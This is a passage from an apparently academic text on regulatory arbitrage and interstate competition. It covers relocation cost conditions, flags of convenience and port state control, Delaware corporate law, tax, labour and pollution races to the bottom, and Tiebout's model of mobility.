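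A firm can also move production abroad and keep selling at home. It then pays for freight, tariffs and supervision of a distant plant or supplier. The move lets it escape rules about how a product is made, such as those on wages, factory safety, pollution and the treatment of animals, but not rules about the product itself. If a state bans small cages for hens but still lets shops sell imported eggs from caged hens, farmers can move the cages abroad and keep their customers. Service firms can do the same. Many online gambling companies serve the whole world from Malta or Antigua, where the law is favorable to them.

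Changing a legal seat means paying lawyers, fees and sometimes tax, but nobody has to relocate. The change lets a company or ship escape rules that depend on where it is registered, such as company law and some taxes. The company's shops and factories stay where they were and remain subject to the rules there.

Money and data are usually the cheapest things to move. Apple used Irish subsidiaries to avoid tax on billions in profits, and when Irish officials closed that route, it shifted the arrangement to Jersey, in the Channel Islands. People can move money just as quickly to escape rules that protect depositors or investors, and they can move data to escape privacy law. They can also send computation abroad if the destination has suitable chips and enough power.

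### When the move pays

A move pays when

S > F/T + C

where S is the yearly saving from the laxer rule, F is the one-off cost of moving, T is the number of years over which the actor expects to benefit, and C is the yearly cost of being away, such as freight or worse access to customers.

Suppose a state requires clothing factories to install expensive fire protection. Moving abroad costs a factory $6 million, or $600,000 a year spread over ten years, and operating there adds $500,000 a year, for a total of $1.1 million a year. The table shows what three factories would gain or lose each year by leaving, first at that cost and then with the $6 million halved.

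| Factory | Yearly saving from the laxer rule | Net gain if moving costs $6 million | Net gain if moving costs $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.5 million | +$0.4 million | +$0.7 million |
| B | $1.0 million | −$0.1 million | +$0.2 million |
| C | $0.7 million | −$0.4 million | −$0.1 million |

Only A leaves at the higher price. The lower price cuts the yearly cost of the move to $800,000, so B leaves too. C still stays, because cheaper removal doesn't reduce the $500,000 a year it would pay for being away. If that $500,000 were also halved, the threshold would fall to $550,000 and all three would leave.

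Whether moving pays depends heavily on how long the owners expect the rule to last. If they expect the fire rule to last only three years, the $6 million comes to $2 million a year and even A stays put. It also depends on the firm's size, since a large firm often saves more than a small one but pays about the same legal fees.

When the home state bans an act outright, S is whatever the act is worth to the person who wants it. S can be very large for someone who wants to end a pregnancy or to die, which helps explain why people with little money still travel for these acts when they can raise the fare.

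S measures what a rule costs the regulated party, which may have little to do with the harm the rule prevents. Factory B might have wide exits and few workers, or it might be a firetrap. The condition predicts who will leave, but estimating the resulting harm takes more information.

### The law of two prices

B saves the same amount whether or not A has already left. Partnoy calls this the "law of two prices". As with the bank's share and derivative, no amount of trading closes a gap that a rule creates. He points to foreign currency, where onshore and offshore prices have stayed apart despite enormous trading volumes.

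So departures continue until everyone whose saving exceeds the cost of moving has left, or until a legislature changes one of the rules. They don't fade by themselves, as profits from financial arbitrage do. But the cost of moving may change along the way. Rents and wages can rise in a popular destination, which discourages latecomers, but lawyers and suppliers also gather there and make the next move cheaper.

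The one benefit Partnoy sees in this is information. When A leaves, the home state learns that its fire rule cost A more than $1.1 million a year, but not whether the rule was worth that much to the people who worked there.

### What holds firms back

Rules differ all over the world, and many of the differences are worth money, so Pollman asks why there isn't more regulatory arbitrage. She starts from five constraints that Victor Fleischer had identified, which she lists as legal, transactional, professional, ethical and political.

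A move may not legally free a company from its home state's rules. In many tax systems, officials can disregard an arrangement whose only purpose is to avoid tax. Suppose factory A's owners think there is a 30 percent chance that its home state will find a way to apply the fire rule anyway. Their expected saving falls from $1.5 million to $1.05 million, which is less than the $1.1 million the move costs, so they keep the factory where it is.

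Transactional constraints are the costs of doing business in a less suitable form. In Fleischer's example, a company could keep its managers in check most cheaply under Delaware's company law, but it would save tax by incorporating in Bermuda. It will choose Bermuda only if the tax saving exceeds what it loses by giving up Delaware law.

The professional constraint is that lawyers and accountants may refuse to approve an aggressive scheme because they could lose their licences and reputations. The political constraint is that legislators may punish a firm that embarrasses them. Both can be weak for a rich client, who can shop around for advisers and may have friends in the legislature.

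Most of these constraints fit into the cost condition, since they lower S or raise F or C. The ethical constraint is different, because an executive who thinks the act is wrong may refuse however large the gain. But moral arbitrage often happens where people disagree about whether the rule is moral. A doctor who thinks an abortion ban is unjust will feel no ethical pressure to respect it, and may feel obliged to help patients get around it.

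Pollman adds two constraints. The first is social licence, the approval a business needs from the people it affects. In 2017, after a series of scandals and a long dispute over whether its drivers were employees, Uber faced closer government oversight, restrictions on its licence to operate and pressure to change how it was run. This constraint depends on publicity, so it affects a well-known consumer company more than a maker of obscure components.

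The second is bundling. A firm can rarely take one law from a place and leave the rest, and it also needs investors and skilled workers. California has high taxes and costs, yet it has produced many of the world's most innovative companies. Pollman credits its mix of laws and resources, including strong intellectual property protection and employment law that makes it easy for workers to change jobs. A firm that left to escape one Californian rule would lose the whole mix.

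Firms therefore try to separate the laws that come bundled with a jurisdiction. When Facebook changed its terms to escape European privacy law, it moved the handling of 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its American headquarters. It could still keep the Irish office, which it had for the low corporate taxes. Arbitrage will increase as it gets easier to choose laws separately like this.

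Some businesses can't use arbitrage because they have to operate where their customers are. The scooter company Bird could have launched only in cities whose laws already suited it, but there were too few to provide the growth its investors wanted. When it ran into trouble with other cities, it often used its riders' support and lobbying to get new rules, and then came back. Pollman and Jordan Barry use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for a business plan that depends on changing the law. Such a plan makes sense when a firm needs access to a particular place, or when the rules are unfavourable nearly everywhere.

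### Ships and their flags

Changing a ship's flag is the clearest case of a move on paper. Every ship must register with one country, and on the high seas that country's law governs most of what happens on board, including safety and working conditions. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but many ships have none. The modern practice of using foreign flags began as moral arbitrage. The International Transport Workers' Federation traces it to an American shipping line that used Panama's flag in the 1920s to get round Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol.

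An open registry accepts ships whose owners have little or no connection with the country. *Flags of Convenience*, a critical account by the campaign group NGO Shipbreaking Platform, describes registries that agents run from branch offices, typically sharing the profits with the state. The state earns income without needing a shipping industry, and shipowners get low taxes, light regulation and often the freedom to hire a crew of any nationality. Owners can also change flags quickly if another registry offers better terms.

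These registries now dominate the industry. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45 percent of the world fleet's 2.5 billion tons of carrying capacity at the start of 2026, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025) reports that European owners controlled about 36 percent of the fleet, but only 16 percent of it flew a European flag. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, yet only 789 ships flew the Greek flag.

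Ships can change registries quickly. Panama's fleet shrank by 15 percent in the first eight months of 2026, while those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands each grew by 8.7 percent, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026). These figures show how easy the move is, but they don't establish that every owner was escaping a rule, since owners change flags for many reasons, including politics and sanctions.

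Crews bear much of the harm. Shipowners abandoned 6,223 seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, according to the ITF. Abandonment means the owner won't pay for the crew's journey home, leaves them without supplies, or cuts ties with them, for instance by not paying wages for two months or more. One Indian sailor told the ITF that he and three crewmates had been stuck on a ship off Nigeria without pay since June, and that he had missed his new daughter's first Christmas.

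The ITF classes 82 percent of the abandoned ships as sailing under flags of convenience, its term for flags of a country other than the owner's. By its estimate only about 30 percent of merchant ships fly such flags, which would make those ships roughly ten times as likely to be abandoned as others. Bias can explain little of so wide a gap, although the ITF has campaigned against these flags since 1948 and draws up the list itself. The gap may arise more because owners who mean to cheat their crews seek out lax flags than because the flags make owners worse, but even then a lax flag makes the cheating easier to get away with.

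The harm also varies greatly among open registries. Liberia had 17 abandonments in 2025 with more than 6,000 ships, while Tanzania had 41 and Comoros 34 with far smaller fleets. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each show at most one of the 19 possible signs of poor performance that the shipowners' trade body checks for. Open registries have spread without a wave of sinkings. MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026) cites the insurer Allianz as finding that ship losses remain near historic lows.

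A ship has to dock somewhere to trade, and port officials can board it and detain it if it falls short of international standards. *Port State Control*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency, calls this a "second line of defence" behind the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Countries apply the treaties they have joined to every ship that visits their ports, so an owner gains little by registering in a country that hasn't joined them.

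European countries and Canada pool their ship inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. They rank flags on white, grey and black lists by how often inspectors detain ships flying them. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands on the white list. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors detained Liberian ships in about 4 percent of inspections and Panamanian ships in about 6 percent. Among flags on the black list, the rate was 23 percent for Comoros, 29 percent for Tanzania and 32 percent for Cameroon.

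The lists raise C in the cost condition for a flag with a bad record. Since 2011 inspectors have chosen which ships to inspect by risk, and a ship can count as low risk only if its flag is on the white list. Delays in port are expensive, so a cheap flag with a bad record can cost a shipowner more than it saves. A registry that wants large, modern ships now has a commercial reason to keep its record clean.

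There is some evidence that inspections improve the ships themselves. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff found 63 percent fewer faults in 874 repeat inspections than in the previous ones. Part of that drop may be chance, since a ship that does unusually badly once will tend to do better next time. SWZ|Maritime, a Dutch trade magazine, reports that the share of Paris MoU inspections ending in detention fell from about 5 percent in 2008 to 4 percent in 2017, even though inspectors were by then concentrating on riskier ships. The rate was still 4.18 percent in 2025, higher than just before the pandemic.

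Owners have responded by moving again. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, used six years of inspections of 7,500 vessels and found that ships in poor condition were more likely to change flag, possibly to avoid the next inspection. Some ships avoid Europe's regular inspections by passing along its coasts without calling at its ports. Others fly false flags. In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee heard that 529 ships had done so in the past year, and it approved the first international guidelines on ship registration, according to PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines*. Flying a false flag is fraud, not arbitrage, but its spread suggests that even the laxest genuine registries have become too demanding for the worst ships, or too easy to target.

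### Two tests of whether actors move

A sudden change in the law gives a cleaner test than ship registries, which have had a century to attract business. One came in July 2017, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission published a report on The DAO, a project that had raised money by selling digital tokens to the public. The regulator concluded that the tokens were securities, so laws protecting investors applied to them and probably to many other token sales.

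Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, asked whether token sales then moved to Europe, where there was no comparable crackdown. They counted monthly sales in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021 and compared the change in Europe after July 2017 with the change elsewhere. Sales in Europe rose from 2.6 a month to 18.7, while the average for the other regions rose from 0.5 to 2.7. Europe's increase was about 14 sales a month larger than the average increase elsewhere.

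That figure overstates the shift, because token sales boomed everywhere after mid-2017 and Europe started from a larger base, with 109 of the 254 earlier sales, or 43 percent. If sales in every region had grown by the same factor, Europe would still have come out about 11 sales a month ahead by this measure. Its share of the later sales was 1,008 out of 2,022, or 50 percent. The rise from 43 to 50 percent is a modest shift, and Sharma and colleagues also find a shift with methods that measure proportional growth.

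The extra sales may also not have come from America. The researchers ran the same comparison for North America and found a gain of 1.3 sales a month, not a loss. The boom could be hiding a decline in North America's share, but the figure is no direct evidence of an exodus. The researchers do not claim that the American report caused the change, since other things happened in crypto markets at the time. Switzerland and Malta were also offering clearer rules, and firms may move for clear rules as well as lax ones. The data often record a project's legal address, which may not be where anyone worked. This matters less for investors, because changing the address may be enough to change their protection.

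Greenbaum's *No Country for Cybersecurity Arbitrage* examines a legal gap that firms seem to have ignored. Most rich countries ban people from breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works. Security researchers complain that this hinders them, because they often have to break a lock to find out whether a product is safe, and some have faced legal threats for doing so. When Greenbaum wrote, Israel was the only developed market economy with neither such a ban nor a treaty obligation to introduce one. Its Supreme Court had confirmed in 2013 that Israeli copyright law contained no implicit ban.

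Israel also had a huge cybersecurity industry. With about 8 million people, the country exported more in the field than all other countries combined, excluding the United States. Greenbaum found "scant evidence" that the lack of a ban had drawn the industry there. Accounts of Israel's success credited military training, government support, public spending on education and the country's exposure to attack. Multinational companies with offices in Israel didn't mention the lack of a ban among their reasons for coming.

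Silence is weak evidence, because a company might not advertise that it came to do what is illegal at home. But Greenbaum explains why the gap may have been hard to use. Security firms often have teams in several countries that work on the same problem around the clock. To exploit Israeli law, a firm would have to keep the lock-breaking inside Israel and stop colleagues elsewhere from helping. Many countries also ban trafficking in lock-breaking tools, so sending the results to another office could itself be a crime. A small Israeli startup could avoid those problems, unless it hoped to be bought by a foreign company that would worry about them. Military and security agencies had little need for the gap, because the bans often exempt them.

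These barriers are among the continuing costs that C represents, and they can be high even when opening an office is cheap. A token seller could change its legal address and keep selling to the same investors online, but a security firm would have had to cut its Israeli researchers off from the colleagues and customers who made their work valuable.

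## How states come to undercut each other's rules

The owners of the clothing factories took the fire rule as given and decided only whether to leave, but their legislature can change the rule. Once factory A has gone, taking its jobs and taxes, someone will propose weakening the rule to keep factory B. The destination state may then weaken its own rule to keep its advantage. When states weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep mobile business, they are in a race to the bottom. This is a collective-action problem, in which each state does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

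### Two states and one industry

Imagine two identical states, each with an industry worth 10 a year to its residents. Each state can choose a strict rule or a lax one. Under a lax rule, the industry does local harm of 4, for example by polluting the water. Each state gets 10 if both are strict and 6 if both are lax. Neither industry moves in either case, because the other state has the same rule.

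If only one state is lax, a share *s* of the strict state's industry moves there. The lax state then has industry worth 10 + 10*s* and suffers harm of 4 + 4*s*, which leaves it with 6 + 6*s*. The strict state keeps 10 − 10*s*.

If a state's neighbour is strict, staying strict gives the state 10 and undercutting gives it 6 + 6*s*, so undercutting is better only if *s* is above 2/3. If the neighbour is already lax, staying strict gives 10 − 10*s* and matching the neighbour gives 6, so matching is better if *s* is above 0.4.

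| Share that moves (*s*) | Lone lax state gets | Lone strict state gets | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 8 | Strict, whatever the other does |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5 | The same as the other |
| 0.8 | 10.8 | 2 | Lax, whatever the other does |

Below 0.4, each state does better by being strict, whatever the other does. Between 0.4 and 2/3, "all strict" and "all lax" are both stable, since neither state gains by being the only one to change. Above 2/3, each state undercuts whatever the other does, and both get 6 when they could have had 10. Game theorists call this last case a prisoner's dilemma, and *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* describes the race to the bottom as one.

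In the middle range, the outcome depends largely on what each state expects the other to do. A rumour that one state is about to weaken its rule could lead both to weaken theirs. A simple promise to stay strict could prevent this, because a state that trusts its neighbour to keep its rule has no reason to weaken its own. Above 2/3, a promise is not enough, since each state gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it.

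The greater the harm, the more mobile the industry must be before a state gains by loosening its rules. If the industry is worth *V* and the harm is *h*, a state gains by matching a lax neighbour when *s* is above *h*/*V*, and by undercutting a strict one when *s* is above *h*/(*V* − *h*). Once the harm reaches half the industry's value, no state gains by undercutting first, however mobile the industry is. Races therefore mostly threaten rules against harms that are modest compared with the industry's value, or that look modest to the state that would permit them.

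### When the harm crosses the border

Suppose half of the harm each state causes now falls on the other. If both are lax, each suffers half of its own harm and half of its neighbour's, so each still gets 6. But a state that goes lax alone bears only 2 + 2*s* of the harm it causes, and gets 8 + 8*s*. Its strict neighbour loses business and suffers the other half of the harm, which leaves it with 8 − 12*s*.

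A state now gains by undercutting a strict neighbour when *s*, the share of the industry that would move, is above 1/4, down from 2/3 when the harm was local. It gains by matching a lax neighbour when *s* is above 1/6, down from 2/5. If 30 percent of the industry would move, both states would have stayed strict before, but now each undercuts the other.

*Federalism and Environmental Regulation* treats spillovers and the race to the bottom as separate problems, because a state may be too willing to allow pollution that drifts into a neighboring state even if no firm can relocate. The example shows how the two problems can make each other worse.

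The direction of the spillover affects whether states can solve the problem by bargaining. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, notes that two states that pollute a shared lake can each offer to cut back if the other does too. An upstream state gains nothing from a cleaner river downstream, so its neighbour has to offer it something else, such as money. Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, and Oates thinks that problem needs a global solution.

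### What the example leaves out

The two states in this example are the same size, so it leaves out one of the most common patterns in practice. Suppose a small state has industry worth 1 and a large one has industry worth 10, with local harm still at 40 percent of the industry's value. The small state gains by undercutting once *s* is above 1/15, because even a small share of the large state's industry is large relative to its own. The large state never gains by undercutting first, and it loosens its rule in response only if *s* is above 0.4. For any mobility in between, the small state becomes a haven and the large one keeps its rule. Some business escapes, but there is no race to the bottom. Open ship registries look much like this.

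The example also treats each state as a single person who weighs the industry's value against the harm. In real legislatures, factory owners can lobby, while hens, children and foreigners can't vote. If legislators count only half of a local harm of 4, they behave as if it were 2, and the two thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.25. Moral rules are especially vulnerable to this because they often protect those who have little political power.

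A legislature that thinks an act is gravely wrong may keep its ban no matter how much business lifting it would bring. The American states with total abortion bans, for example, have kept them even though residents travel to other states for abortions.

Real rules also come in many degrees of strictness. States deal with each other for decades, so a state may choose not to undercut its neighbour because it expects retaliation. In the example, only the industry can move, but the people the rules protect can sometimes leave too.

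### Delaware and the race for corporate charters

Much of the debate about races between states began with American company law, which sets what managers owe to shareholders. Each company is governed by the law of the state where it has its legal seat, and most large American companies have theirs in Delaware, one of the smallest states. Romano (2014) reports in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* that Delaware got an average of 17 percent of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000, and more than 20 percent in the later years.

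In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom". Managers choose where a company registers, so he thought a state that wanted registration fees would write laws that favored managers at shareholders' expense.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that he agreed with Cary that companies can change their legal seat cheaply and that states compete for the revenue, but he thought Cary had overlooked the capital market. If a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies registered there. Those companies will pay more to raise money, and may fail or be bought in a hostile takeover, after which the managers lose their jobs. Managers who foresee this will choose law that protects shareholders, and states will compete to supply it.

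Romano mostly agrees with Winter, and concludes that competition has tended to produce the company law that investors want. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk has argued that states race to the top on some issues and to the bottom on others. He and his colleagues single out laws that protect managers from takeovers. Their focus seems right, because Winter's argument relies partly on takeovers to discipline managers, and these laws weaken that discipline.

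Scholars also disagree about whether states really compete. In 2002 Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued that other states barely try to take business from Delaware. Romano answers that they compete defensively, by revising their own company law to keep local firms from leaving. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, sees the main pressure on Delaware as coming from the federal government, which can take over an issue if Delaware handles it badly.

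Recent events fit Romano's account of rivalry better than Kahan and Kamar's. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and Tesla moved its legal seat to Texas. In March 2025, as other companies left or threatened to leave, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a controlling shareholder. Cary would have called this a step towards the bottom. Those who agree with Winter could answer that many of the blocked lawsuits would have cost shareholders more than they recovered.

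Winter's argument doesn't carry over easily to moral arbitrage. It works because investors can refuse to buy shares, so cheating them costs the company money. People who drink from a polluted river can't hurt the polluter financially by refusing to deal with it unless they are also its customers, workers or investors.

### The California effect and the race to the middle

The political scientist David Vogel described in his 1995 book *Trading Up* how states can also push each other toward stricter rules. California adopted strict limits on car exhaust, and manufacturers who wanted to sell there had to meet them. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere, and other states tightened their standards. Vogel called this the "California effect".

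Winter uses "the top" to mean the best law, which could be quite permissive, while Vogel uses it to mean stricter law. Vogel's mechanism also needs a rule about the product itself, such as an exhaust limit, because a car maker can't escape such a rule by moving its factory.

The effect has been easier to find for products than for pollution policy as a whole. Developing countries that export cars to places with strict exhaust rules tend to have stricter exhaust rules themselves. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined how much industries in each American state spent on controlling all kinds of pollution from 1977 to 1994, and found that California played at best a minor role (*Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*).

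Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, argues that both sides have overlooked reasons for states to imitate each other. A state that copies a common rule can see how it has worked elsewhere. Companies already know the rule, and it fits with the rules of the other states where they operate. A state with ordinary laws is also less likely to provoke federal intervention. States have imitated each other in company law, where Romano reports that 32 states and the District of Columbia have adopted some version of the same model code.

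This would be fairly good news for anyone worried about moral arbitrage, since states with similar rules leave few gaps to exploit. But Magnuson warns that a mediocre rule can displace a better one simply because more states already have it, and that states which copy each other experiment less. A new moral protection starts out as an unusual rule, so if Magnuson is right, a state that wants to be the first to ban small cages for hens faces pressure to conform even before any farmer threatens to leave.

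### When competition does no damage

Competition does no harm in the model Oates and Schwab built in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), whereas in the two-state example it could only hurt. Local governments compete for investment to raise wages, and the residents of each jurisdiction set a tax on capital and a limit on pollution by simple majority vote. They choose not to tax capital, and they tighten the pollution limit until going further would lose them more in wages than the cleaner air is worth to them. These choices are also the best ones for society as a whole.

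The race disappears because residents gain nothing by accepting dirtier air merely to attract another dollar of investment. Firms invest in a place until one more dollar of capital adds only as much to output as its owners take in returns, so nothing is left over for residents. Residents still accept some pollution because it lets local businesses produce more, but they weigh that benefit against the harm just as they would if no rival existed.

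Now suppose the local government taxes capital. Each new dollar of investment brings in revenue, so the government has a reason to loosen the pollution limit to attract it, and so do its neighbours. The incentive is especially strong for governments that lack other ways to raise money. Oates cites several models from the 1980s in which such governments also spend too little on public services.

Oates lists the other conditions for the good result. Each government must be too small to affect the national return on capital, none may plan its rules around its neighbours' reactions, and the pollution must stay local. Oates and Schwab also found that the result can fail when residents differ, for instance because some live on wages and others don't.

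Oates himself says these conditions are demanding. He defends local rule-making on the grounds that the alternative is flawed too, because a national government is likely to impose one standard everywhere, which will be too strict for some places and too lax for others. He cites simulations by John List and Charles Mason in which local standards did better than a uniform one if places differed a lot and pollution started out fairly low, but worse otherwise.

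The model also defines the right rule by what residents would pay for it. That makes sense for smog, which residents breathe, but less sense for rules protecting those whose welfare isn't counted, such as animals, or for people who think a protection should not be for sale. Competition could therefore be efficient by this measure and still weaken a moral rule.

### Corporate tax

Corporate tax shows what can happen when moving is easy, although most taxes are not moral rules. A company can often shift profits to another country on paper. *The Missing Profits of Nations*, by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, reports that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018.

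Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated how much profit companies shift to tax havens. In havens, foreign-owned firms report far more profit for each dollar of wages than local firms do, while in high-tax countries they report less than local firms. The researchers treated the unusually high profits in havens as money earned elsewhere, and put the total at 36 percent of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries in 2015.

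Newer estimates are similar. Wier and Zucman put the share at 37 percent for 2019, and the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, put it at 35 percent for 2022, or about $1 trillion. The share apparently stopped growing but did not fall, at least before the global minimum tax began to apply in 2024. The exact level is open to dispute because Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have shown that an American dataset often used for such estimates counts some haven profits twice.

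Studies of how one country responds to another are better evidence of tax competition than large flows to havens, which don't prove that countries cut their rates to compete. *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) reviews several of these studies and reports some evidence that rich countries lower their tax rates when others do. It also cites research that found countries in Latin America and Africa competing through tax holidays, periods when a new investor pays no tax.

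But governments can all cut taxes at the same time for a shared reason, such as a recession or a change in economic thinking. Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson, whose work Magnuson cites, tested this with data on American states from 1965 to 2006. After accounting for nationwide shocks and slow responses, they found that states tended to move their capital taxes in the opposite direction from their rivals. They concluded that the long decline in those taxes came from shared shocks, not a race to the bottom.

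Competition between countries probably explains part of the fall in corporate tax rates, though it is hard to say how much. The damage to budgets is smaller than the fall in rates suggests, because many governments removed deductions as they cut rates. In rich countries, corporate tax revenue has held up fairly well as a share of national income.

### Labour standards

Factories are harder to move than profits. The best-known evidence that countries compete by lowering labour standards comes from Davies and Vadlamannati's 2011 paper, which covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They measured standards with an index of 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as limits on unions and strikes, but not minimum wages or working conditions. They then tested whether each country's standard moved with the average across all other countries in each year, giving more weight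 to larger economies.

When labour standards elsewhere fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change, a country lowered its own by only 3.8 percent. The link was much clearer for labour practices than for labour laws, which suggests that governments kept their laws and stopped enforcing them. The published version of the study, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), uses data from 135 countries over 17 years and reports the same contrast. It finds competition among both rich and poor countries, but the strongest competition is among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

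Standards would also move together if countries copied each other's improvements. Davies and Vadlamannati acknowledge this, but argue that there was a race because standards were falling over the period. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, think that isn't enough to show one. They looked only at cases where the standards of a country's competitors had fallen from one year to the next, and tested whether the country's own standards then fell too. They treated countries that exported similar goods as close competitors, and gave more weight to larger exporters. In two samples covering most of the world's states over nearly three decades, they found no evidence of a race.

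The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition to sell exports, while Davies and Vadlamannati had in mind competition to attract foreign investors. A government might ignore its export rivals and still be lenient with a foreign company that is choosing where to build. But the objection about direction applies to both kinds of competition, so the evidence for a race to the bottom in labour standards is weaker than it first appears.

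A government that fears losing business may never pass a protection it would otherwise have adopted. Scholars call this regulatory chill. It is hard to measure because no law changes, so even a perfect test of falling standards could miss it.

Willborn's *Labor Law and the Race to the Bottom* asks why American labour lawyers believe so firmly in a race to the bottom. Of 73 law articles since 2001 that took a position, 61 accepted the idea, most of them with a paragraph of analysis or less. Of 23 articles in economics and political science, 16 rejected it. These counts show that the disciplines differ, but not which is right. Willborn also makes an argument about which rules are at risk.

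Some labour rules create more value than they cost. Workers' compensation, for example, pays injured workers without a lawsuit, which can be quicker and cheaper for both sides, so a state that repealed it might become less attractive to employers. Barenberg (1995), in *Law and Labor in the New Global Economy*, counts workers' compensation among the fields where American states have avoided a race to undercut each other, and gives the same reason.

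Other rules, such as some minimum wages, take from employers to give to workers. Willborn accepts that competition can do damage here, but he still thinks a race is far from inevitable. Barenberg argues that location helps slow it, because firms in many industries gain more from being near suppliers, skilled workers and good roads than they would save on wages by moving. In the cost condition, these advantages make *C* large. Clothing and shoe factories depend on them less, and Barenberg notes that such factories have visibly moved.

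Moral rules often burden people who get little of the benefit. A ban on child labour may eventually pay for itself when better-educated children grow up, but the factory owner who loses cheap workers today won't see much of the gain.

### Pollution

Some American air pollution fell before the federal government set national standards in 1970, which suggests that states don't always sacrifice clean air for jobs. Oates finds that emissions of soot and dust had been falling since the late 1940s, and by 1956 there were 82 local programmes to control air pollution. Measurements from about 80 urban and 20 rural areas show that the concentration of these particles dropped substantially between 1958 and 1970. People could see and smell the smoke, and cities such as Pittsburgh and St. Louis cleaned it up without orders from Washington. Emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, however, kept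 growing until 1970.

Oates also reports that many states have set stricter rules on pesticides and hazardous waste than the federal minimum, which a state competing to loosen its rules would have little reason to do.

Another test came in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities back to the states and cut federal funding. List and Shelby Gerking found no general decline in environmental quality or spending on pollution control afterwards. Daniel Millimet found that industry spent more on controlling pollution than the earlier trend predicted. In another study, which Oates describes, Millimet and Per Fredriksson found that states raised their spending when their neighbours were strict but didn't cut it when their neighbours were lax, the opposite of what a race to the bottom would produce.

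Later studies have looked at enforcement. Federal law sets many American pollution standards, but state officials do much of the inspecting and fining, so a state can compete by going easy on polluters without changing any law. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) examined how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, but they did so whether those rivals were stricter or laxer, which doesn't fit a race to the bottom.

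Konisky has since changed his conclusion. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, he and Woods studied 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. This time they found robust evidence of the lopsided pattern the theory predicts. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The longer period is a good reason to give the new study more weight, but it covers a different set of rules and doesn't overturn the earlier finding on water or hazardous waste.

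Many American states have also passed "No More Stringent" laws, which forbid state officials to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, compared when states passed these laws and how much the laws covered, and found that economic competition between states helped to drive their spread. The federal minimum stops these states from setting weaker rules, but it can also become the strictest standard they apply.

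For both pollution and labour, then, the clearest signs of states undercutting each other are in enforcement. One likely reason is that weakening a law takes a public vote, which newspapers report and opponents can fight. An agency that inspects fewer mines or ignores a sacked union organiser attracts much less attention. A company deciding where to build cares how a state treats firms in practice, so a state can undercut its neighbours while its laws look as strict as theirs.

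## The argument that more mobility reduces the harm

In the two-state example, only the industry could move. If miners could leave as easily as mining companies, a state that stopped inspecting its mines would risk losing them, along with their work and taxes. Some economists, lawyers and political theorists conclude that the way to reduce the harm is to make moving easier for everyone. In outline, they argue that:

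1. people whom a state's rules harm or constrain can leave it;
2. states value those people as workers, taxpayers or customers;
3. so states compete to treat them well; and
4. people who still disagree about the rules can live apart, each under rules they accept.

The argument covers both a worker in a factory without fire exits, who wants to reach a stricter state, and the Lovings, who needed a more permissive one. The factory's owner is also constrained, and the four steps apply equally to the owner's escape and the Lovings'. So supporters have to show that the good departures outweigh the bad ones.

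### Tiebout's model

The idea that people can shop for a government comes largely from the economist Charles Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. He was answering a problem Paul Samuelson had set out two years earlier. A public good, such as national defence, is one a person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. People have a reason to understate how much they want such a good, because they hope to enjoy it while others pay. So a government can't easily find out how much to provide.

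Tiebout thought that local governments could escape this problem. A family that wants good schools will choose a town that spends heavily on them, and someone who prefers golf will choose a town with a municipal course. By moving, or by staying put, people reveal what they want. His model makes seven assumptions:

1. People are fully mobile and move to the community that best fits their preferences, which don't change.
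2. They know how communities differ in taxes and services, and respond to the differences.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs don't limit where they live. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm another community.
6. Each pattern of services has a best population size, at which the average cost is lowest, because something such as land is in fixed supply.
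7. Communities below that size try to attract residents, those above it try to lose some, and those at the right size try to stay there.

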